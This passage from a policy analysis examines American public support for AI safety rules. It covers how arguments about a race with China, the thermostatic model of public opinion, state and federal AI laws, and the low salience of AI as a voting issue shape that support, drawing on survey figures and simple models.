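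- **Common humanity:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include common safety standards.

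Neither the nationalist article nor the common humanity article had a clear effect on either answer. The article on the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which appears to be a proportional drop in an average score, not a drop of 27 percentage points.

The only message that changed people's views moved them away from racing. This is not strong evidence, because the result could be due to chance. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one. It is also odd that Musk's warning had an effect when Hawking's similar one didn't.

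The nationalist article's failure is informative but limited evidence. The comparison group had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment measured only the effect of a further argument, not the effect of mentioning the race at all. The participants also answered in 2018, more than four years before most people had used a chatbot, and they were asked about military spending, not rules for companies.

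The more lasting finding may be that people didn't see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. On average they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between their answers was practically zero (−0.05), but it would have been strongly negative if they had thought the two were opposites. Among those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment.

Lundgren and Tallberg's 2025 experiment in seven countries also used random assignment, but it weighed safety against innovation, not against the risk of losing to a rival. A pollster could easily run a better test by asking one group whether they support mandatory testing of frontier models, and asking a second group the same question after a sentence saying that opponents believe it would let China take the lead. A third group could read that sentence together with a reply. With 1,000 people in each group, the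 margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4 points, enough to detect a shift much smaller than the one Gingrich's pollsters found.

### How much people value the lead

The race argument depends on people caring whether America leads in AI, and most do. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans by RAND, a policy research organisation. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 37% rated it 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% also answered 6 or more.

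Gallup found that 79% of Americans think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 found a similar total of 77%, with 43% calling American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% calling it somewhat important. The surveys agree that about three-quarters of Americans think the lead matters. About four in ten think it matters a great deal.

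RAND goes too far in reading its figures as agreement with the White House that AI is a race America must win, because it didn't ask what people would give up to win. Gallup asked about both the lead and a tradeoff, and found that 79% thought the lead was important and 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% must have held both views, since the two figures add up to 159%. These people already value the lead and still want the rules, so the race argument would not be new to them.

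The AP-NORC poll came in late September 2026, the month Trump told the industry to keep going because of China. Competing with countries like China came last among the goals people rated. Slightly under half gave it high importance, a little fewer than for innovation and far fewer than for human control of AI. Protecting workers scored about as high as human control, and most people also gave high importance to growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. Labow reports that the parties largely agreed on workers and innovation, but Republicans rated competition with other countries higher.

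Another poll, in March 2026, had a similar result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than believed America should lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and writers, paid for the survey. Its members want protection from AI, so the result carries less weight than AP-NORC's.

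Many Americans also think the United States is already behind. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Most experts would put the United States ahead, and so does Trump. The public held a similar view in 2018, when 45% of respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey rated China's AI research above average among industrialised countries and 36% rated America's above average, although only small shares called either country the best in the world.

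People who believe China is ahead may care less about whether America leads. In the Pew survey, 43% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic thought China was ahead, against 30% on the Republican side. But 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, against 54% of Republicans. This limits how much a politician could gain by telling voters that China has overtaken the United States.

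Someone who learns that America is several months ahead might feel that there is time for safety testing, or might feel, like Trump, that the lead is worth protecting. None of these polls shows which reaction is more common, so correcting the public's impression could raise or lower support for safety rules.

One finding in the RAND survey could help the race argument later. People who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for age, sex and education, but familiarity made little difference to how much they worried about China leading. RAND concludes that wanting America to lead is partly about seizing an opportunity, while worry about China comes from broader views of the country. If so, people may value leading more as more of them use AI. Using Chinese AI didn't seem to bother many of them, though, since DeepSeek's app became the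 most downloaded in both the Apple and Google stores after its release.

### Why the results differ

The results look less contradictory side by side. In every row, the left-hand figure is for rules, limits or caution.

| Survey | What stood on the other side | For rules or caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first time asked | The fastest development | 66% | 19% |
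| Same survey, after questions about China | The fastest development | 50% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Outpacing China for a decisive advantage | 50% | 23% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Innovation and competitiveness | 62% | 20% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Innovation, with no mention of China | 80% | 19% |

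The share choosing speed stays close to 20% in five of the six rows, whether or not the question mentions China. The exception is the survey that had people think about the threat before they answered. Adding China to one of the options seems to have little effect, but making people dwell on it has more. A politician's speech or an advertisement is more like the survey that had people think about the threat.

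The share choosing rules varies much more, from 50% to 80%. One reason is that some polls gave people the option to be undecided. In the Fox News polls almost everyone picked a side. In the AI Policy Institute's question, 27% picked neither, and in Gingrich's survey 17% were undecided at the end. Some of those people would have chosen rules if pressed.

The policies also differed. A "careful approach" requires little of anyone, while "limits on its development" suggests that the government will restrict AI. The rules in the AI Policy Institute's question applied to every country, so supporting them meant wanting America to police the world's AI. That alone probably lowered support by a few points.

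These questions mostly don't specify how likely safety rules are to make America lose the race. Change Research wrote of *potentially* ceding the lead. The Fox News poll presented staying ahead as a goal but didn't specify whether caution would mean losing the lead. People who doubt that rules would give China the lead could choose the rules without feeling that they had given up much.

A voter could turn against a rule without caring any more about China than before, if she became more certain that the rule would end America's lead. The voter in the earlier example scored the rule at −3 for the lead. She might score losing the lead at −10 but see only a 30% chance that the rule would cause it. If she became certain that it would, her score would drop to −10. Her total would then be (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × −10) = −0.2, and she would narrowly oppose the rule.

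A poll that stated as fact that safety rules would hand China the lead would probably find less support for them, perhaps much less. It would also be a worse guide to the real debate, in which nobody can promise that a testing rule would have that effect. The danger for supporters of rules is that events could make the loss of the lead look certain. A Chinese model that was plainly better than any American one would do that much more effectively than an advertisement. The release of DeepSeek's R1 was a milder test than a clear Chinese lead would be, because R1 came close to the best American models without clearly beating them. Two months later, most voters still wanted strict rules.

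Support for AI safety rules depends partly on whether the poll question offers a middle option. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME that people see stopping AI as unrealistic and giving companies free rein as risky, so they want "some third way". A question with only two options pushes those people towards whichever sounds closer to what they want. The institute's 2024 poll offered guardrails as the middle option. But if the choice is between binding rules and unlimited speed, people who want something in between will choose binding rules, even if voluntary testing would satisfy them. Opponents of a bill could win some of them back by offering a milder alternative, as the institute's questions about data centres showed.

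One popular middle option is to slow China down instead of speeding America up. In the 2024 poll reported by TIME, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. The poll in Axios found 62% in favour of a similar ban. By June 2026, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware in the AI Policy Institute's survey, the widest party gap it found. In 2025, Change Research found majorities for both keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Much of the public seems to want safeguards at home and restrictions on China, which is roughly what Biden tried.

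This combination helps explain why people can worry about China and still reject the conclusion that safety rules have to go. It also lets politicians act on the race argument without changing those rules. But it works only while export controls keep China behind, and it offers nothing to voters who think the controls have already failed.

The other middle option is an agreement in which both countries slow down, which would remove the trade-off if it worked. Americans were at least open to the idea in 2018, when they weakly agreed with cooperating even if it meant losing some of America's advantages. But they weren't confident it would happen. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people put the chance of the two countries cooperating at 40% to 48%, depending on the issue. They thought cooperation was most likely on making AI systems share human values and least likely on preventing surveillance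 that violates privacy.

Distrust of China is a bigger obstacle. In Gingrich's survey, 74% of voters did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and 4% trusted it a great deal. Distrust was higher among Republicans (82%) than Democrats (66%). The voters who care most about America's lead may therefore be the hardest to persuade to support a mutual slowdown, unless the agreement lets American inspectors check what Chinese companies are doing.

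## How the public reacts when rules are added or removed

Support for AI safety rules can change in response to the rules themselves, as well as to arguments about China. Public demand for more government action on an issue falls when the government does more and rises when it does less, which political scientists call the thermostatic response. Many AI polls ask whether the government should do more, and the share who say yes can fall either because people have turned against rules or because the government has already added some.

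### How the thermostat works

*The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995) compares the public to a thermostat, which turns the heat on when a room is colder than its setting and off once the room is warm enough. Most people couldn't say what the government spends on the army, but they have a rough sense of whether it is doing less than they would like, and they tell pollsters when it is. Once the government has done enough, the demand for more dies down.

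Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, write this as an equation:

R = P* − P

P is the actual amount of policy, and P*, the preferred level, is the amount the public would choose. For the public as a whole, P* is the preference of the median person, the one in the middle if everyone lined up from wanting the least policy to wanting the most. R, the relative preference, is how much more policy the public wants than it has, and it is negative when the public wants less.

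Pollsters can measure R but rarely measure P*. Few people could name the right budget for hospitals, so pollsters ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. Researchers then subtract the share who say "too much" from the share who say "too little" and call the result net support.

Nobody can do the subtraction in the equation directly, because opinion comes in percentage points, policy comes in dollars, and P* is invisible. Researchers estimate this instead:

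R(t) = a + b₁ × P(t) + b₂ × W(t) + e(t)

Here t is the year, a is a constant, and e is what the other terms don't explain. W stands for things that probably change the preferred level, such as how threatening a rival country looks. The key coefficient is b₁. If it is negative, people ask for less as policy grows. If it is zero, they either don't notice the policy or don't react to it.

Another equation describes the politicians:

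change in P(t) = c + b₃ × R(t−1) + b₄ × Z(t−1) + u(t)

Z covers other influences, such as which party governs, while c is again a constant and u is the unexplained part. The equation uses last year's opinion because governments settle most of a budget the year before. If b₃ is positive, policy grows after the public asks for more. That doesn't prove politicians are responding to the public, because both may be reacting to the same events. Soroka and Wlezien expect b₃ to be larger on issues people care about a lot.

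Together the equations make a loop, in which demand brings more policy and more policy reduces demand.

### Two causes for the same poll result

A hypothetical scale of AI rules runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest anyone has proposed). If the median voter wants 60 and current rules are at 20, demand for more rules is R = 60 − 20 = 40. If Congress then passes a testing law that raises the rules by 15 points, R falls to 60 − 35 = 25. Demand for more rules has dropped by more than a third, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be.

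Suppose instead that, from the same starting point, Congress does nothing, but months of advertisements about China persuade the median voter to want only 45. R is again 45 − 20 = 25. A pollster who asked whether the government should do more would get the same answer in both cases, even though supporters of rules won a law in the first and lost some public support in the second.

The race argument could also succeed without changing the poll result. If the government scrapped 15 points of rules while the advertisements lowered the preferred level by 15 points, R, the gap between the preferred and actual levels, would stay at 40.

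| What happens | Preferred level (P*) | Actual rules (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Congress adds rules | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| The race argument persuades people | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| It persuades people and the government removes rules | 45 | 5 | 40 |

A fall in the share of people who say "we need more rules" can mean that new rules satisfied them or that support for regulation weakened. Support can also weaken while that share holds steady. To tell what has happened, pollsters need a question whose meaning doesn't depend on current law. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes questions about what the government should do from questions about whether it should do more or less than now. For AI, the extra question could be "Should companies have to let independent experts test their most powerful systems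 before release?" If Congress passed a testing law and support for testing held steady while "do more" fell, people would have got what they wanted. If both fell, people would probably want less regulation than before.

Verasight's question about independent review and Quinnipiac's about safety standards are already close to this. A drop in support for either would be worse news for supporters of AI rules than an equal drop in the share who want "more regulation". Asking people what rules they think exist now would also help, because they can only react to rules they have noticed.

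There is a precedent for a rival changing what people want at home. In a 1995 article, Wlezien measured how many more Americans disliked the Soviet Union than liked it. When that figure rose by one point, net support for defence spending rose by about 0.66 points the same year and another 0.60 the next. At the same time, support for social programmes such as health and education fell by about a tenth as much as support for defence rose. But wanting more social spending didn't make people want less defence.

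On those figures, a 20-point rise in dislike of the rival would add about 25 points to support for defence and take only two or three from support for each social programme. Support for AI rules would also fall only slightly if it responded the same way. But social programmes compete with the army only for money, whereas the race argument presents safety rules as slowing the AI development that keeps the country strong. The effect on AI rules could therefore be much larger. The 16-point drop in Gingrich's survey suggests that it can be, though that drop was measured only during the survey.

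### Tests on government spending

Budgets are a good test of the model because they change by a known amount every year. Wlezien compared American spending decisions from 1977 to 1991 with answers to the same yearly survey questions. When Congress raised the defence budget by 1%, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 points. The reaction was weaker for social programmes, where a 1% rise in the total budget lowered net support by about 0.18 points. Except on welfare, people didn't seem to follow the budgets of individual programmes.

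Soroka and Wlezien then extended the test to Britain and Canada, using data from the late 1970s to the early 2000s. They were particularly interested in federalism, the division of power between national and regional governments. Britain was highly centralised for most of that time. The United States and especially Canada are federal, so citizens there may find it harder to tell what "the government" is doing.

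| Country | Where people wanted less as spending rose | Where spending followed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence, health and education, and more weakly roads | Defence and health |
| United States | Defence, welfare, health, education, environment and cities | All of these except cities |
| Canada | Welfare and environment, and more weakly defence | Welfare and health |

The British public responded most strongly. An extra £1 billion for defence, about 4% of the budget, lowered net support there by 15 points. In America, an extra $10 billion, about 3%, lowered it by 2.1 points in the first year. Canadians mostly reacted to total social spending and hardly noticed changes in particular areas other than welfare.

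Soroka and Wlezien expected this order because of federalism, but three countries are too few to prove it, and the Canadian figures cover fewer than 20 years. They studied the same three countries in their 2010 book, also called *Degrees of Democracy*, and again concluded that the strength of the response depends on how important an issue is to the public and how a country divides power.

Politicians responded to public opinion too. When net support for defence spending rose by 22 points, the defence budget grew by 3% to 4% in both Britain and the United States. But British governments largely ignored opinion on domestic spending other than health, even though the British public followed spending closely. Soroka and Wlezien attribute this to the parliamentary system, in which the cabinet controls the legislature and can ignore the polls.

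Most people learn about policy from the news. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a podcast interview, Soroka and Wlezien describe collecting every sentence about spending changes from 17 newspapers and six television outlets since 1980. The coverage tracked real spending fairly well on defence, welfare and health, and the public reacted to it. Soroka and Wlezien didn't find the same pattern on education and the environment. Where people did react, they responded more to the build-up of coverage over several years than to the latest change.

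That is a reason for caution in applying the model to AI. A reporter can write that a budget went up, but no single number sums up AI rules, so a reader would have to work out whether a 72-hour reporting deadline in one state matters more than a voluntary agreement in Washington.

### Which issues the model fits

In the draft paper *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues doubt that ordinary citizens follow budgets at all. They think most people guess which way policy is going from the president's party, knowing that Democrats tend to expand government and Republicans tend to shrink it. Their example is Barack Obama's health care law. Its central feature, a requirement to buy insurance, came from a conservative think tank, and the whole plan resembled one by the Republican Mitt Romney. But people took it for a liberal law because a Democratic president proposed it and Democrats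 passed it.

They illustrate the mechanism with an invented electorate on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of voters are to the left of 30, a third between the parties, and a third to the right of 70. Under a Democratic president, only the left-hand third say the government should do more, so the poll shows 33%. When a Republican takes over, policy moves to the right of the middle third, who then also say the government should do more. The poll rises to 67%, although nobody has changed their views.

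The model's main limit is that people can guess policy from the president's party only if the parties regularly take opposite sides. On issues where the parties agree, or fight only now and then, people can't do this, so the thermostat shouldn't work.

To test this, Coggins and colleagues built 66 time series of public opinion, each on a separate issue, from 364 survey questions that pollsters had asked 7,693 times in total. For the longer series, they measured whether opinion moved away from the president's party in an average year.

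| Type of issue | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Taxes, health, regulating business | 20 of 21 series moved away from the president's party, about half of them by more than chance would explain |
| Nonpartisan | Education, crime, space, science and technology | 4 of 10 moved away, none by more than chance would explain |
| Cultural shift | Equal rights for black Americans, women and gay people | All three rose by about four to seven points a decade, whoever was president |

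On the cultural issues, people changed their minds, and more tolerant young people replaced older ones. Someone who comes to support equal rights has no reason to stop when a new president takes office.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the issues partly by judgement, so the table is better as an illustration than as a strict test. But the difference between the partisan and nonpartisan issues is large. Atkinson and colleagues later used 27 series of at least 40 years each for the published book and kept the same three types.

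Soroka and Wlezien explain the pattern differently. They think the public responds to policy changes only on issues it finds important. Coggins and colleagues answer that crime and Social Security are important to Americans, yet the public doesn't respond to policy changes on either, because the parties offer much the same policies.

The newest test suggests that people respond to both spending itself and the president's party. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, studied American opinion on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. Net support for more spending fell as total social spending rose. It was also about three points lower under a Democratic president, regardless of spending. Accounting for the president's party barely reduced the effect of spending. Wlezien's 1995 study had found no sign that people reacted to the president's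 party, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues think this reaction has grown since.

### Which type AI is

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) gives the best measure of R for AI rules. It reports the first round of the centre's 2026 survey, which polled 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. In that round, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 8% said "too much" and 26% said "about the right amount", so net support for more regulation was 57 points. The share who said "too little" was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. It was 43% even among the small group who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive.

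The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled each of eight issues better or worse than he had. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. The figure was 22% among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. But 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, but only about ten points smaller than the gaps on immigration and the economy. Some of those people probably answered out of party loyalty, without knowing either politician's views on AI.

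AI safety rules are currently closest to a nonpartisan issue. Majorities of both parties want more of them, and an unusually large share of people see little difference between the candidates. The rules fit the cultural type badly because opinion on cultural issues moves in one direction for decades, while the share of people in Gallup's polls who think AI does more harm than good fell and then rose again within three years.

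Public opinion on AI rules may not stay nonpartisan. The two parties have argued about rules that restrict companies since the 1930s, and regulating business is already a partisan issue. If party leaders took opposite sides on AI, it would probably become a partisan issue too. Demand for AI rules would then grow under Republican presidents and shrink under Democratic ones.

A cycle like that would be a fairly small threat to majority support. Public opinion on business regulation moved away from the president's party by an average of 0.41 points a year over 65 years, or less than two points per presidential term. At that rate, even eight years of a Democratic president would lower support for AI rules by only about three points. A widening gap between Democrats and Republicans could lower support far more, but that wouldn't be a thermostatic response.

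### American AI rules since 2025

Applying the model also requires P, the actual level of the rules. Nobody publishes an index of P, but the direction of each change is fairly clear.

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and its safeguards. States then began to pass their own rules. California's SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will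 require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Federal AI policy became harder to interpret in June 2026. Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

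| Date | Change | Effect on the level of rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Down |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | Up |
| June 2026 | Trump's order and the action against Anthropic | Up in practice, voluntary on paper |
| September 2026 | Trump announces that companies will police themselves | No new binding rules |
| January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect | Up |

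The level of regulation fell from a low starting point and has partly recovered, mostly because of a few states. No federal law in the table requires companies to test a model before release, although most Americans say they want such a law. When rules fall this far short of what people want, the model predicts a result like the 65% who answered "too little" and the 8% who answered "too much".

The changes over time are harder to explain. If people had noticed the June order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and seen them as new regulation, the share answering "too little" should have fallen by the second round of the Annenberg survey, in June and July 2026, but it did not clearly fall. Many people may not have heard about the events, or may have seen them as a dispute between the government and one company. Or the amount of regulation people want may also have risen, cancelling the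 effect.

The Annenberg survey also started too late to show how people reacted to the January 2025 repeal. The race argument was becoming more prominent at the time, so the share of people asking for more rules could have stayed steady even as the amount of regulation they wanted fell. However, two months after the repeal, Change Research found 62% in favour of strict rules on a question that named a type of rule and a drawback, so any drop in support was probably modest.

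### If strong rules pass in 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature (or two-thirds of each house to override his veto). Suppose Congress passed a law requiring companies to test frontier models and report serious incidents, and the law took effect.

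The model predicts that the share saying "too little" would fall, and that most of the people who left it would move to "about the right amount". The past studies mostly concern budgets, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. The share could fall 10 or 15 points over two years without anyone having changed their mind. A fall of less than about five points could be chance in surveys of Annenberg's size. Opponents of the law would probably present the fall as proof that the public had turned against regulation, and only a question about a fixed rule could show whether they were right.

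Support for the law itself should hold up. If more people came to say there was "too much" regulation than "too little", either the law would have gone further than the median voter wanted, or voters would have come to want less regulation than before.

A new law would also reduce the pressure for the next one. In the model, politicians expand policy when people ask for more, so Congress would have less reason to strengthen the rules once demand had fallen. Demand depends on what people believe about the rules, so a weak but well-publicized law could satisfy many of them. Supporters who accepted such a law as a first step might lose much of the public demand for a better one.

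The reaction could begin before the law passed. Soroka says in the interview with Matt Grossmann that some news coverage is about policies governments are still discussing, so people may react to changes that haven't happened yet. Grossmann points out that support for Obama's health law fell while Congress debated it, and that support for repealing it later fell when repeal looked likely.

It is less clear how people would react to a law signed by Trump. If they respond to policy itself, as Soroka and Wlezien think, they should ask for fewer new rules once the law takes effect. If they judge policy by the president's party, they may assume that a Republican government is still cutting rules, and demand for more would hardly fall. Atkinson and colleagues expect people to respond to the president's party even when the parties share power, as they did in 2019 and 2020, when Trump faced a Democratic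 House. But they expect a weaker response then, because people get mixed messages about who is in charge. Both explanations therefore allow for a smaller drop in demand after a law Trump signs in 2027 than after one a Democratic president signs in 2029.

The model also implies that if Congress froze the state laws and put nothing in their place, the level of rules would fall and more people should say there is "too little" regulation. If the race argument prevailed in Washington, the public would then become more eager for rules, unless the argument had also lowered the level of rules that people prefer. This is a reason to expect support to last while the government does little, and demand for more rules to weaken after a major law.

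### Whether state and federal rules blur the signal

Annenberg asked what "the government" had done without specifying federal or state. When asked which should take the lead on AI, 52% chose the federal government. Someone thinking mainly of the federal government could reasonably say in 2027 that it had done "too little", even if California, New York and Illinois were all enforcing new laws.

The research gives good reason to expect public confusion about AI rules. Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien explain in *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness* (2019) that when several levels of government act in the same area, people may get plenty of information but find it hard to interpret. In their comparison of 24 countries, people reacted less to welfare spending where the press was less free. For AI in America, overlap between governments is probably a bigger problem than limits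 on press freedom.

The overlap is worse for AI than for schools or roads. California's law applies to companies whose products people use in every state, so someone in Ohio may benefit from rules that no Ohio politician voted for and no local newspaper covered. State laws can therefore add rules without much reducing public demand for more. The share of people answering "too little" could stay near 65% for years while the rules grew, and the poll would then exaggerate how unprotected people are. The steady demand would also help politicians who want a federal law.

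The confusion could work the other way if Congress replaced state laws with a single federal one. The bill that House Democrats rejected in June 2026 combined audits with a freeze on state laws. Had it passed, the audits would probably have got more attention than the freeze. Many people might have concluded that the government had acted and stopped asking for more, even if total regulation had barely risen. Pollsters could check for this by asking separately about regulation by Washington and by the respondent's own state, and whether states should keep the power to set stricter rules.

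## Whether people care enough for their support to count

A senator who reads that 80% of voters want AI safety rules still doesn't know whether any of them would vote differently because of it. That depends on salience, or how much voters care about the issue compared with others. Most voters care about AI much less than about prices or health care, though more than they did a year ago. Pollsters measure salience in three ways, which give very different figures for the size of that gap.

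### How pollsters measure it

The strictest way to measure whether people care about an issue is to ask an open-ended question. For Napolitan News Service (2026), pollsters asked 2,000 registered voters in February to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy came first with 29%, immigration had 17%, and even climate was listed, with 1%. AI was not listed separately. Some people may still have mentioned it, because 6% of answers went into "other", and an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" could have counted as the economy.

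Answers to open-ended questions follow the news closely. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, was not listed separately in mid-January, reached 13% two weeks later and fell to 6% by mid-February.

The second way is to make people pick from a list. In a typical example, Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from 16 options. A list reminds people that AI exists, but they still have to leave out most of the things they care about.

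The third way is to ask people to rate each issue. Gallup (2024) asked whether each one was extremely, very, somewhat or not important to their vote. People don't have to choose between issues, so the figures are much higher. The figures also depend on which ratings the pollster counts as important. In 2024, 52% of registered voters rated the economy extremely important, and 90% rated it extremely or very important.

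Imagine a voter who cares most about prices, then about health care, then about AI. She'd answer "prices" to an open question, pick prices and health care as her top two, and rate all three issues very important. If 35% of voters were like her and nobody else cared about AI, AI would score 0%, 0% and 35%. The real figures look much like that:

| Survey | How people answered | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
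| Napolitan News Service, February 2026 | Named one issue in their own words | No row of its own |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Top two issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Could name several issues as among the most important | 35% |
| Gallup, October 2026 | Rated "extremely important" | 30% (data-centre construction) |

AI's rank also depends on how finely the pollster divides the list of issues. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, the top two issues were the economy, named by 85%, and the cost of living, named by 84%, which are largely the same worry. Health care had 69% and the war with Iran 64%. People could evidently name several issues, since these figures and AI's add up to 337%.

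No single method is correct. The open question comes closest to measuring what people think about without prompting, and the ratings come closest to measuring what might annoy them if a candidate got it wrong. A senator deciding whether to block a bill probably learns most from the middle method, because voters also have to choose, and one or two issues crowd out the rest.

### Where AI stood in 2025 and 2026

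In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants more public pressure for AI rules, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by foundation staff, reports that respondents who got no prompting ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

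By early 2026, AI was becoming more important to the public. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the past year than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by the same firm in which AI outranked guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. Both findings can be true, since those three could be among the ten issues ranked below AI. An issue near the bottom of a list has more room to rise, so AI's rapid gain is weak evidence of how far it will go.

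The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two issues, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% to 6% ranked AI that highly. Rounding makes these figures rough, but people who believe AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a voting issue.

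Perhaps many of the 27% didn't mean it. It is easy to tell a pollster that extinction is likely, but acting on that belief would mean changing a good deal about one's life. Jain's own explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022.

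In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the economy was still far ahead as a voting issue. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. The economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Data-centre construction was extremely important to 30%, compared with 47% for Iran. The 30% figure is high for something that was barely a political subject a few years ago. But data centres raise electricity bills and take up farmland, so a voter can care a lot about them without caring at all about testing frontier models.

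Salience can also fall quickly. In June 2022, just after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote. Four months later, that share had fallen by 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law in between, so some people may have thought the government had dealt with the problem, as the thermostatic model would predict. Others probably stopped thinking about it.

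### What low salience does to 80% support

Soroka and Wlezien expect b₃, the pull of public demand in their policy equation, to grow with salience. A simple way to write that down is to multiply it by a salience weight, s, between 0 and 1:

change in P(t) = c + s × b₃ × R(t−1) + b₄ × Z(t−1) + u(t)

If s is 0, politicians ignore the public on this issue, and only the other influences (Z) matter. If s is 1, public demand has its full effect.

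Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of voters want stricter AI rules and 20% don't, so R, their net support, is 60 points. If b₃ is 0.1, then at full salience that support would add 6 points a year to the rules, on the scale from 0 to 100. Suppose also that company lobbying and the race argument together take away 3 points a year, and that nothing else affects the rules.

| Support | Salience weight (s) | Public's pull | Lobbying and race argument | Change in rules |
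|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | +0.6 | −3 | −2.4 |
| 80% | 0.6 | +3.6 | −3 | +0.6 |
| 70% | 0.1 | +0.4 | −3 | −2.6 |
| 70% | 0.6 | +2.4 | −3 | −0.6 |

With 80% support, the rules get weaker at low salience and stronger at high salience. The two pulls cancel out when s is 0.5.

The bottom half of the table shows what would happen if the race argument persuaded one voter in ten to change sides. Supporters would lose only 0.2 points a year at low salience, but 1.2 points at high salience, enough to turn a gain into a loss. Opponents of rules therefore gain little by persuading the public until many people care about AI. The 16-point drop in Gingrich's survey would matter far more in a year when AI was a leading issue than it did in 2024.

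Polls don't measure s directly. It should rise when the 6% and the 35% do, but it isn't equal to either. The equation also unrealistically gives everyone the same weight. If the 80% who want rules had a weight of 0.05 and the 20% who oppose them had a weight of 0.3, the supporters would pull with a force of 4 and the opponents with a force of 6, so the minority would win. Most people who work at or invest in an AI company presumably care about AI laws more than the average supporter of testing does.

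### The midterms

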